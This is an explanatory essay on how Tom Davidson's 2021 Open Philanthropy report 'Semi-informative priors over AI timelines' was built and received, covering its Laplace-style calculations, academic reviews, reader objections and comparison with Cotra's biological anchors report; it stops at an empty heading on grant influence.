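# How Tom Davidson's "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines" Was Received

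## What the report calculated, and why it was written

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* estimates when people might develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, published the report on 25 March 2021. Davidson defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

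The method leaves out most of what people debate about AI. Davidson asked readers to imagine going into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people treat as the start of the field. Once a year they learn only how many AI researchers there are, how much computation those researchers use, and whether anyone has built AGI yet. Davidson then asked what probability of AGI would be reasonable for them in 2021.

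A prior is a probability that somebody holds before looking at a given body of evidence. Davidson called his "semi-informative" because he based it on a few facts about past effort and the record of comparable technologies, without considering how AI systems work or how good they are. Forecasters call this an outside view. To take an inside view, they would identify the steps that lead to AGI and estimate how long each will take.

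### The 2016 forecast

The year 2036 comes from a claim by Holden Karnofsky (2016), who led Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he gave "transformative AI" at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

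He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that readers tended to take this for something milder. To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

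Karnofsky wrote that without the forecast, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not so high a priority. Outsiders could hardly check the forecast, because he relied on a large number of undocumented conversations, especially with three researchers who were also close friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He said they were not a representative sample, but he thought the available surveys of experts recorded mostly off-the-cuff answers.

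Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, prompted Davidson's investigation and guided it. A colleague, Ajeya Cotra, was meanwhile taking an inside view of the same question. Davidson chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's. The comparison is inexact because Karnofsky's estimate was for transformative AI, an easier milestone than AGI, since an AI could transform the world while lacking many human abilities. Davidson's probability also takes into account that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

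### Laplace's rule

Davidson began with the rule of succession, a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and he assumed at the outset that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. To get the probability of success on the next trial, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then takes the fraction of successes.

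When the rule is applied to AGI, each calendar year can count as a trial, which gives 64 failures from 1957 to 2020. Adding the two imaginary observations makes 1 success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. If AGI isn't developed that year, the chance in 2022 is 1/67, and so on. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, the chance of AGI is about 20%.

Davidson rejected this figure because of what the same rule implies about 1956. The rule starts with one imaginary success in two trials, so it gives the first year of AI research a 50% chance of producing AGI, and the first ten years a 91% chance. Those odds are far too high given how ambitious research projects usually go. Changing the length of a trial doesn't help, because the first trial gets a 50% chance whatever its length. The chance of AGI within the first ten years would be 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year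 trials. Sixty-four failures lower the estimate a lot, but it is still too high because it started so high.

### The four inputs and a worked example

Davidson's repair was to keep Laplace's picture of repeated trials and let the user set four things that Laplace's rule had fixed or left implicit:

- **First-trial probability:** the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at one half.
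- **Virtual successes:** the number of imaginary successes added at the start, which controls how slowly the estimate falls as failures pile up. Laplace used one, and Davidson mostly did too.
- **Start date:** the point from which failures count. Davidson mostly used 1956.
- **Definition of a trial:** a calendar year, or a given percentage rise in research effort or in computation.

Write the first-trial probability as 1/N. With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n), so the chance that it fails is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). To find the chance that the next m trials all fail, one multiplies m such fractions together. Nearly everything cancels, and subtracting what remains from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

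m / (N − 1 + n + m)

With calendar years as trials, n is 64 and m is 16. For N = 300 the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which was Davidson's central estimate at this stage. The table shows the chance for this and other values of N, along with the chance each would have implied for the first 16 years of research, when n was 0.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 16 years | Chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
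|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 94% | 19.8% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The less someone expected quick success, the less failure should change their estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, six decades without AGI lower the estimate for 2036 by only a tenth of a percentage point. One of Davidson's main conclusions was therefore that "we have tried for ages and failed" cannot by itself justify a probability below about 5% for 2036. Within this framework, someone can only justify a lower number if they thought, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

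Davidson's first-trial probability, an input to his calculation, was 1/300, or about 0.3%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives it as 4%, which is roughly the chance by 2036 that the calculation produced.

### Where 1/300 came from

So the result depends almost entirely on N, the input with the least evidence behind it. Davidson tried to estimate N from four reference classes, groups of past cases that AGI might resemble.

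Davidson gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he discounted it and cautiously estimated a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a 1/300 chance in the first year.

Davidson derived one upper limit from technologies that transformed work and society. He counted two such transformations in all of history, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions, assumed that they are likelier in years of faster technical progress, and got a limit of about 1/130. He got another upper limit, of about 1/100, from the other ambitious technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020, because if he gave each of them a high probability, the model would predict far more breakthroughs than anyone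 expects. The best data were on mathematical conjectures. The research project AI Impacts had found that a notable open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI and gave this class the least weight.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He described all of these arguments as fairly weak and thought someone could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

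Virtual successes and the start date mattered less, at least when each trial is a calendar year. Halving the virtual successes to 0.5 lowers the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. Moving the start date back to 5000 BC, on the assumption that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers it to 3.1% if each year is weighted by its technological progress. Davidson used this weighting because technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, and it reduces the seven millennia before 1956 to only 139 trials. If every year counted as a full failed trial, the chance would be about 0.2%.

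The model also assumes that every trial has the same underlying chance of success, which is plainly untrue of a technology that must be built in stages. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, while holding fixed the chance of finishing within the first 100 years. The estimate for 2036 rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because this version shifts probability from the early years to later ones. Davidson assumed nothing about how many of the achievements were still missing in 2020. Someone who thinks that several hard, unrelated ones remained would get a much lower estimate.

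### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude unit of research effort when that effort is growing, so Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total years researchers had worked on AI. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the work required.

Davidson set the size of a trial by taking 4.3% as the normal yearly growth of a research field, the average for American researchers between 1930 and 2014. A field growing at that rate completes one trial a year, so the results match those for calendar years. His preferred source for AI, a count of peer-reviewed papers, showed faster growth of about 11% a year, or roughly 2.6 trials. That makes about 164 failed trials by 2020 and 41 more trials by 2036. With N still at 300, the formula gives 41/504, or 8%. The estimate doubles rather than rising 2.6-fold because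 faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances.

Computation was growing faster still, but it was harder to say how much of it should count as one trial. For one method, Davidson used an OpenAI finding about image recognition to infer that a 1% increase in research was equivalent to about a 5% increase in computation. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run cost $100 million by then, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Other methods started from estimates of the computation that a human brain performs in 30 years, or that nervous systems performed over all of evolution. They gave higher figures, partly because some of them counted failures only from a recent date. Davidson averaged the methods and arrived at 15%.

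This is the least reliable of the three central figures. Someone isolated since 1956 would know nothing about OpenAI's experiments, and Davidson admitted that the comparisons with brains and evolution departed somewhat from the spirit of the exercise.

### From three estimates to one

That left 4%, 8% and 15%, depending on what counts as a trial. Davidson combined them with a hyperprior, a set of weights over several versions of the model. The weights have to change as evidence comes in. Suppose first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weight. A run of 64 failures would have had a 12% chance of happening if 1/10 were right and a 94% chance if 1/1000 were right. Updating on the failures cuts the weight on 1/10 from a third to about 7% and lowers the combined chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

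Davidson did the same with his different kinds of trial, and gave some weight to the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He ran the calculation with cautious, central and aggressive inputs.

| Inputs | First-trial probability (per calendar year) | Starting weight: calendar years | Starting weight: research effort | Starting weight: computation | Starting weight: AGI cannot be built | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
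|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1/1000 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% | **1%** | **5%** |
| Central | 1/300 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | **8%** | **20%** |
| Aggressive | 1/100 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | **18%** | **35%** |

The aggressive case also starts most of its counts in 2000, which removes much of the effect of past failure. The 1% and 18% ends of the range each result from choosing several inputs that all push the estimate in the same direction. They are not the bounds of a statistical confidence interval, and Davidson regarded both as quite extreme.

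Davidson said he set the weights by intuition, called the choice of reference classes "highly subjective", and expected other people using the same framework to get different answers. Three academics reviewed the report, and an online calculator let anyone enter their own numbers.

Davidson offered the 8% as an outside view, not as his overall view of when AGI would arrive. In the accompanying summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he described the outside view as a starting point that readers could move up or down based on what they knew about AI itself. For example, a reader in 2021 might have thought AI systems were so far from AGI that nobody could build it before the end of 2025. Davidson calculated that adding this assumption alone lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

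## The academic reviews and the replies to them

Open Philanthropy received three reviews of the full report before publication. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser wrote one together, and the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern wrote one each. The draft they reviewed gave a central estimate of about 7% for AGI by 2036 and a range of 1% to 17%, slightly lower than the published figures. Davidson linked to the reviews and his responses at the end of his summary.

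Halpern called the report "the most serious attempt to estimate when AGI will be developed" that he had seen, but added that he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He thought 7% was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, but he objected to the goal of producing one. Hájek and Strasser raised a similar objection.

### One number or a set of them

The draft gave a precise figure of 7.3%. In a passage a critic later quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hájek and Strasser objected that such precision ("including a decimal place!") was unsuited to such a vague question and to inputs that were also vague and partly arbitrary. They thought a wider range was appropriate. They also raised the stronger possibility that the evidence might call for an imprecise probability, in which a set of probabilities represents a state of belief and no single number is right.

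Hájek and Strasser, citing the philosopher James Joyce, raised the view that the evidence is too thin to support a single probability, so the reasonable state of mind is a whole set of them. By contrast, if the evidence permits any single probability from 1% to 18%, one reasonable person may hold 3% and another 12%, and each has a number to act on. On the view that Hájek and Strasser raised, both people are wrong to settle on one number.

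The difference affects how someone should bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2036. Someone whose probability is exactly 8% should buy it for 7 cents and sell it for 9. Someone whose belief is the whole set of probabilities from 1% to 18% has a clear reason to buy only below 1 cent and to sell only above 18 cents. At 8 cents, buying is a good bet under some probabilities in the set and a bad one under others, and lowering the price to 7.5 cents doesn't change that.

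Davidson offered his range as a set of permissible answers, each resulting from inputs he found plausible. For his own final estimate, he used the hyperprior to combine the competing versions of the model into a single figure, published as "about 8%" after rounding to the nearest whole percent.

The case for giving a single number has some merit. A forecaster who replaces 8% with "between 1% and 18%" leaves out the judgement that 8% is a better guess than 2% or 17%, and could instead give 8% and say how uncertain it is. The range also needs endpoints, and nothing in the evidence makes 1% a better lower bound than 0.7%. But Davidson's preference for 8% over, say, 5% rests on weights he set by intuition, so the objection to a single number is stronger here than it would be against a forecast with a long track record behind it.

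### What to do when unsure of the probability

Halpern wanted a forecast to distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin whose bias is unknown. We would give heads a probability of one half for either coin, but we have good grounds for that number only with the fair one. Halpern objected that averaging several probability measures, one for each version of Davidson's model, discards this information about confidence.

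The loss doesn't matter for people who maximise expected utility, who multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. Halpern preferred a rule he had published with Samantha Leung in 2015, under which people minimise weighted regret. An action's regret is the difference between what it yields and what the best available action would have yielded. People using the rule calculate each action's expected regret under each probability measure, multiply it by that measure's weight, and choose the action whose largest weighted expected regret is smallest. The weights change with evidence, as they do in a hyperprior, and once one measure has all the weight, the rule leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility.

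Davidson replied with an example about whether to invest in AI safety research, using these payoffs:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Five measures have equal weight. AGI is near on one of them and far away on the other four. Investing has a utility of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a utility of 1 either way. The expected utility of investing is therefore 3 × 1/5, or 0.6, so someone who maximises expected utility doesn't invest. Someone who minimises worst-case regret invests, because the regret from investing is at most 1, if AGI is far away, while the regret from not investing is 2 if AGI is near.

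Whether expected utility and regret lead to different choices depends on *x*, the payoff from investing when AGI is near. Expected utility favours investing when *x*/5 exceeds 1, or *x* > 5. Regret favours it when *x* − 1 exceeds 1, or *x* > 2. The two rules lead to different choices only when *x* is between 2 and 5, and above 5 both favour investing.

Under each of Davidson's five measures, the timing of AGI is certain, which keeps the arithmetic simple but isn't much like his report. If the measures instead run from 1% to 18%, his published range, with equal weight on each, the worst expected regret is 0.18(*x* − 1) for not investing and 0.99 for investing, so the regret rule favours investing once *x* exceeds 6.5. Someone who maximised expected utility with a single probability of 8% would need *x* to exceed 12.5. Both rules favour investing for a funder who thinks that preparing for an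 early AGI would be worth a hundred times the alternative.

Another known weakness of ranking options by their worst regret is that adding an option can reverse the order of the existing ones. If Davidson's table included a third use of the money that paid 0 if AGI is near and 3 if it is far away, the worst regret from investing in safety would rise from 1 to 3, while the worst regret from not investing would stay at 2. The rule would then rank not investing above investing, even though the payoffs of both options are unchanged.

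Davidson accepted that merging the measures was a substantive choice that suits only some decision rules. He left out the alternatives because he wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis. To compare decision rules, he would have had to list a funder's possible actions and estimate the value of each for different arrival dates. He thought this would be exciting further work.

### The early end of the curve

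Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, dated 9 December 2020, began by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout and force readers to dig for them. His main objection, in another passage quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, was to the shape of Davidson's curve. The model gives the highest probability to the first year of research and slightly less to each year after that. If the true distribution is low at first and highest somewhere in the middle, the model is most wrong about the early years. Hanson was therefore more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate a median than a low percentile, and he regretted that the report's main products were "exactly these problematic low percentile estimates".

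The table shows how large the mismatch can be. All four curves have a median of 299 years after 1956, as Davidson's model does when N is 300. A log-normal curve is a bell curve drawn on a scale where each equal step multiplies the number of years by the same factor.

| Distribution of the time to AGI | Chance in the first 100 years | Chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model, N = 300 | 25% | 4.2% |
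| Normal, standard deviation 75 years | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Narrow log-normal (95% between 112 and 797 years) | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Wide log-normal (95% between 12 and 7,200 years) | 25% | 4.5% |

Two people can agree that AGI has a 50% chance of taking more than 299 years, yet their probabilities of it arriving within the next 16 years can differ by a factor of almost 50.

Davidson's defence is in Appendix 12 of the report on Open Philanthropy's website. Halpern had asked what he meant by calling his collection of distributions "adequate", and Davidson answered that a different collection, with its settings chosen in a similar way, would not change the results by more than a factor of two. He holds fixed the chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research but lets the median vary. The wide log-normal matches his model on that chance and gives a very similar result for 2036. The normal and the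 narrow log-normal don't match his model on that chance, so they are not counterexamples.

Hanson is right about medians, but Davidson started from a cautious guess of 25% for the first 100 years, not from a median, and that guess largely determines his result. If his model is set to match the narrow log-normal's 1.4% for the first century, it gives about 0.2% for 2021–2036, so the shape of the curve hardly matters. The main question is whether someone in 1956 should have given AGI a one in four chance within a century, and Davidson's main evidence for that was his short list of successful technologies.

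Davidson ruled out normal curves for a different reason. They fall so steeply at the far end that, after 500 years of failure, someone using one would grow more and more confident of success in the coming year. That is a good argument about the late end, but Hanson was worried about the early end, and a log-normal curve can be low early on without having this problem later. The better argument against the narrow curve is that nobody in 1956 knew enough to be 97.5% sure that AGI would take more than 112 years.

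Davidson also checked what would happen if his curve fell more slowly. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.2% if repeated failures never lower the yearly chance. For a completely flat curve, which spreads the probability evenly over calendar years until it runs out, he gave 5.3%. That figure is 16/300, which leaves out the adjustment for the 64 years already gone. With the adjustment it is 16/236, or 6.8%, still less than double the 4.2%. But at a first-trial probability of 1/100, the same adjustment raises his 16% to 44%, about five times the 8.9% from his own model. Davidson also rejected flat curves because they need a date by which AGI is certain to have arrived, but the check still supports him less than his figures suggest.

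He wrote that the argument was "not water-tight" and listed 11 families of distributions, including the log-normal, that he thought his framework could not approximate but that seemed possibly reasonable on a quick inspection.

### Stages, wars and unknown unknowns

Halpern also worried that the chance of success changes over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs in sequence, the forecaster has to recalculate after each one. The chance could also change if a government hostile to AI research came to power, or if one country attacked another to stop it from getting AGI first. Halpern suspected that Davidson had found more such factors the longer he thought, and that ten clever people in a room would find still more. He wanted the model to allow for these "unknown unknowns".

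Davidson replied that the report probably did leave out such considerations, and that readers should take its results as one perspective on the question. He said more about the breakthroughs. Open Philanthropy's version of the report contains three responses to the objection that AI research isn't a series of identical trials, and Davidson discussed the objection at greater length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser.

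Davidson suggested starting the count later, for instance in 1966 if the first decade had no chance of success. With N at 300, this raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.3%, and he conceded that the true chance would rise gradually and not jump in a single year. He also pointed to the versions of the model in which AGI requires several achievements, which had changed the estimate by less than a factor of two. His last response was to drop the idea of trials altogether. The model implies a definite probability for each year, roughly 299/(299 + *n*)² for year *n* when N is 300, and a forecaster can adopt that curve directly as a statement of how long AGI might take. Davidson noted the drawback that, without the trials, there is no particular reason to choose this family of curves.

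Halpern's point about breakthroughs still holds in one respect after these replies. The versions with several achievements don't specify how many are still missing, but Davidson calculated the forecast for someone who knows the number. Applying Laplace's rule to each missing achievement, with 64 years of failure on each, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one is missing, 4% if two are, 0.8% if three are and 0.03% if five are. The chance with three missing is the same even if researchers have already completed 997 out of 1,000, because the model treats the achievements as unrelated, so success on the others doesn't change the odds for the last three. Davidson called that assumption aggressive. Even so, knowledge of the remaining steps can change the forecast far more than the choice of curve, and the observer isolated since 1956 lacks that knowledge.

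Halpern also made two smaller comments. The first was that if the number of AI researchers grows exponentially forever, it will eventually exceed the number of people. This is true, but it doesn't matter before 2100. One of Davidson's sources counted 22,400 published AI researchers in 2019. At the growth rates Davidson assumed, 11% a year until 2036 and 4.3% afterwards, there would be about two million by 2100. The second was that he valued the data on mathematical conjectures more than Davidson did, and considered it relevant to how often breakthroughs happen.

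The reviewers also proposed other reference classes. According to Davidson, these included hard business problems, the time from a technology's conception to its realisation (for computers, from Babbage to Turing), and very hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Davidson thought the method would not give a respectable probability to the philosopher's stone, because the inputs would differ. No serious scientific field is trying to make one, the failures go back much further, and there is far more reason to suspect that it is impossible, whereas human beings already show that general intelligence can exist. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend even more on the forecaster's choice of inputs.

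### Objections from readers

Davidson announced the report on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 March 2021. In the comments under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, one reader defended Laplace's rule, which Davidson had rejected for giving the first year of AI research a 50% chance of success. The reader calculated that if nobody builds AGI before the end of 2028, the rule gives a chance of 8/81, or about 10%, for the eight years to 2036, which is close to Davidson's 8%. Counting in days instead of years makes almost no difference. He added that the Dartmouth participants had been "gloriously optimistic", so a high starting probability might not have looked absurd in 1956. He also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. Davidson had lowered his estimate because AGI is a highly ambitious goal and also because 65 years of work had not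 achieved it, but those years of failure are partly how we know the goal is so ambitious.

Davidson answered that the two figures were not comparable, because he had ruled out AGI only to the end of 2020 when calculating his 8%. When he ruled it out to the end of 2028, he got about 4%. He agreed that the optimism at Dartmouth was some reason for a higher first-trial probability, but not one as high as 50%, since even his best examples of fast and dramatic technical progress had taken more than 50 years on average. He partly conceded the objection about double counting. He said AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 as well, since it would automate nearly all labour, but knowing about the later failures might have influenced his range for the first-trial probability, in which case the range was too conservative.

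Davidson's most interesting reply used a hyperprior. Someone in 1956 might give a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and put the other 80% on Laplace's rule. Under that rule, the chance of 64 failures in a row was only 1/65, so by 2020 nearly all the weight has moved to "impossible". Davidson put that weight at 92% and the resulting chance of AGI by 2036 at 1.6%, though the exact figures for 64 failures are 94% and 1.1%. If Laplace's rule is replaced with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the failures are much less surprising and the weight on "impossible" rises only to 29%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 6.3%, which is higher than under Laplace's rule even though the starting assumption was more pessimistic.

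Even a small initial doubt lowers the estimate. If the starting weight on "impossible" is only 1%, the 20% that Laplace's rule gives for 2036 falls to 12%. The estimate also falls if the alternative is a low probability instead of impossibility. With equal starting weights on Laplace's rule and on Davidson's 1/300, the failures reduce the weight on Laplace's rule to less than 2%, and the combined estimate is 4.5%. A forecaster can keep the 20% only by starting out almost certain of Laplace's rule.

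Another reader raised a selection effect. If an early AGI would have killed everyone, nobody would be here to observe it, so perhaps we shouldn't learn anything from its absence. This makes little difference to Davidson's central case. With N at 300, ignoring all 64 failures raises the estimate from 4.2% to 5.1%.

A harsher objection came in June 2022, when Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the report appeared on the forum LessWrong. One commenter accepted trials as a simplification but thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" with a definite probability, or to tie that probability to the chances of every later attempt. Another defended the model by citing Edison, who tested thousands of materials for a light bulb filament, each test something like a lottery ticket. The critic replied that Edison's search was short and came late in a long history, and that thousands of inventors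 in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light. In the critic's view, the chance of success was zero for most of history, small around 1800, and close to 100% once the materials and the theory of electricity were good enough.

The critic's account fits the history of inventions better than Davidson's model does, and Davidson agreed that AGI could never have arrived in the first three years of research. But the critic was describing how the chance of success looks in hindsight. Someone who believes in a sharp threshold but doesn't know when it will come has to spread the probability over many possible dates, and the result can look much like Davidson's curve. The 1/300 is then best read as shorthand for even odds of success within about 300 years, not as a claim about what anybody might have built in 1957. The critic's argument is stronger for a forecaster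 who can tell how near the threshold is, but they would have to look at AI itself to know that.

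## Its place beside the biological anchors report at Open Philanthropy

Davidson's report came out of an Open Philanthropy research programme called worldview investigations. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky explained that the team would pick out debatable beliefs on which the choice of causes depended, examine the arguments for and against them, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. He wanted to use the results to decide how to divide money between near-term and long-term causes, and which long-term causes to fund.

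The work was harder than he had expected, because each question drew on several fields and didn't fit the methods of any of them. The team started on several questions about AI risk, then narrowed its work to whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. Davidson was newly hired for this work. A year later, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* listed three public reports on the question: Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain, Ajeya Cotra's draft report on timelines, and Davidson's report. The next annual review, Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, added Davidson's study of whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth and Carlsmith's draft on the risk of AI systems seeking power. The team has since wound down as its members left for other jobs.

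### Cotra's method and the two sets of results

Cotra wrote most of her report between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted it on LessWrong that September. She asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. To estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, she used six comparisons with biology, her "anchors". One is based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up, another on the computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution, and a third on the size of the human genome. The other three assume a neural network comparable to the brain but differ in the length of the tasks it must learn. Her central values ran from about 10²⁸ operations for the lifetime anchor to 10⁴¹ for evolution, while GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10²³. She spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10%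 for the possibility that they were all too low. Then she projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, and how fast cheaper hardware and bigger budgets would raise the amount a developer could buy. In her model, the chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that a developer could afford the required computation by then.

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, put the results of both reports in one table in 2021, together with his own overall estimate.

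| | By 2036 | Mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall estimate | over 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two in three |

Cotra's own summary of her original results is slightly more aggressive. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives them as a roughly 15% probability by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

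Davidson's 20% and Cotra's 80% for nearly the same event are compatible, because his figure is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how AI works, and hers uses that knowledge. Moving from 20% to 80% means moving from odds of 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, so her evidence would have to be 16 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2100 as in a world where it doesn't. Moving from 8% to 15% for 2036 needs evidence only about twice as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

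The two reports are easy to reconcile for 2036 but harder to reconcile for 2100. Someone who thinks the anchors are a decent guide to what AGI requires can accept a factor of 16, since Cotra projected that developers would be able to afford most of them within the century. But anyone who doubts that brains and evolution reveal much about the cost of training an AI should stay much nearer to 20%. Cotra didn't start from Davidson's prior. She wrote that her overall probabilities were close to her model's output because the other main ways of approaching the question gave little reason to move away from it.

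Smaller differences also explain part of the gap. Transformative AI is an easier milestone than AGI, and Karnofsky acknowledged that his table simplified by treating the milestones as one. Davidson also assumed that spending on computation would stop growing after 2036, which lowers his later figures.

### How independent the reports are

Similar figures for 2036 from Davidson and Cotra support each other less than they would if the two methods were independent. In Davidson's central case, 30% of the starting weight is on trials defined by computation. He calibrated 25 of those 30 percentage points with Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, and he used her forecasts of what computation would cost. As Epoch AI pointed out, these trials assume that computation is a key driver of progress in AI, which is also the central assumption of Cotra's report. Davidson also thanked Cotra, Carlsmith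 and Karnofsky for comments, so they had some knowledge of one another's views.

The overlap accounts for part of Davidson's result. Removing the computation trials from his central case and rescaling the other weights lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to about 5%. The calendar-year and research-effort versions give roughly 4% and 8% respectively, and by 2020 almost a fifth of the remaining weight is on the possibility that AGI can't be built. For someone who wants independent evidence, the fair comparison is therefore between Cotra's 15% and the reduced figure of 5%, not the original 8%.

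Davidson and Cotra disagreed about how quickly spending on training runs would grow. Davidson's central case has spending on the largest run reaching $1 billion by 2036. Cotra had forecast $1 billion runs for 2025, as a commenter recalled in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion. The same commenter noted that a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had expected far lower spending than either. In 2022 they forecast that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030.

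Developers seldom publish what a training run costs, but the cost can be roughly estimated from the amount of computation. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong post about Cotra's report, includes estimates compiled by the AI model Claude: about 5 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and more than 10²⁶ for its GPT-4.5, both released in 2025. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those runs cost about $70 million and more than $140 million. Other developers may have spent more, and these sums leave out salaries, failed experiments and data centre construction. There is even less evidence for 2026. On this rough evidence, Cotra's $1 billion was too high for OpenAI's final runs in 2025, while Davidson's path looks too slow. Starting from $140 million in 2025, the cost of a run would have to grow only 20% a year to reach $1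 billion by 2036.

A faster rise in spending would not change Davidson's forecast much. In one of his methods, multiplying the cost of the largest run by a thousand less than doubles the chance of AGI by 2036.

### How much weight people gave Davidson's report

One commenter on LessWrong thought funders relied far too heavily on Davidson's report. He had the impression that Open Philanthropy's timelines were two to three times as long as the median safety researcher's, and he suspected that funders treated Cotra's weighting of her anchors as justified when it was arbitrary. He also argued that large engineering efforts in AI had two long-standing goals, AGI and passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. If language models could now pass that test, he argued, Davidson's method had failed to predict it and funders should discard the method.

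The test is reasonable. Davidson's calendar-year version, applied to the Turing test with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and failures counted from 1956, gives a 0.8% chance of success in the three years from 2021 to 2023. Even Laplace's rule, which Davidson had rejected as far too optimistic, gives only 4%. Success in those years would therefore count against any forecast built this way, compared with one based on the progress of language models. That would be a reason to give more weight to evidence about AI itself, which Davidson had always said could move his number a long way, but it wouldn't show that his number was a bad place to start.

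A reply to Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts recommended the reverse. Its author thought the forecasts formed a severe echo chamber, since Cotra and Karnofsky influenced each other through conversation, and the forecasters at Metaculus and Samotsvety had already taken the biological anchors into account. Averaging these forecasts would count Cotra's model several times, so he gave much more weight to pure outside views such as Davidson's. The worry about double counting is sound, but Davidson's headline figure does little to address it, because the computation trials rely heavily on Cotra's work. Without those trials the estimate is 5%, which is closer to the independent view the reply's author wanted.

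Open Philanthropy's published statements don't suggest that its leaders relied heavily on Davidson's figures. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called Cotra's method the best available for a "best guess estimate" and used Davidson's report to argue about the burden of proof. Karnofsky's own estimate of the probability of transformative AI by 2100 was two in three. A weighted average of Cotra's 80% and Davidson's 20% would give that figure if Davidson's had a weight of 22%, but Karnofsky never described averaging them.

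Open Philanthropy reported that the judges of a 2023 essay contest gave probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranging from about 10% to about 45%. Davidson's central curve reaches 9% or 10% in that year, so the most sceptical judge's estimate was close to what the outside view alone gives, and others were far above it. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* includes both reports but says that the organisation has no "institutional view" on AI.

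### Influence on grants

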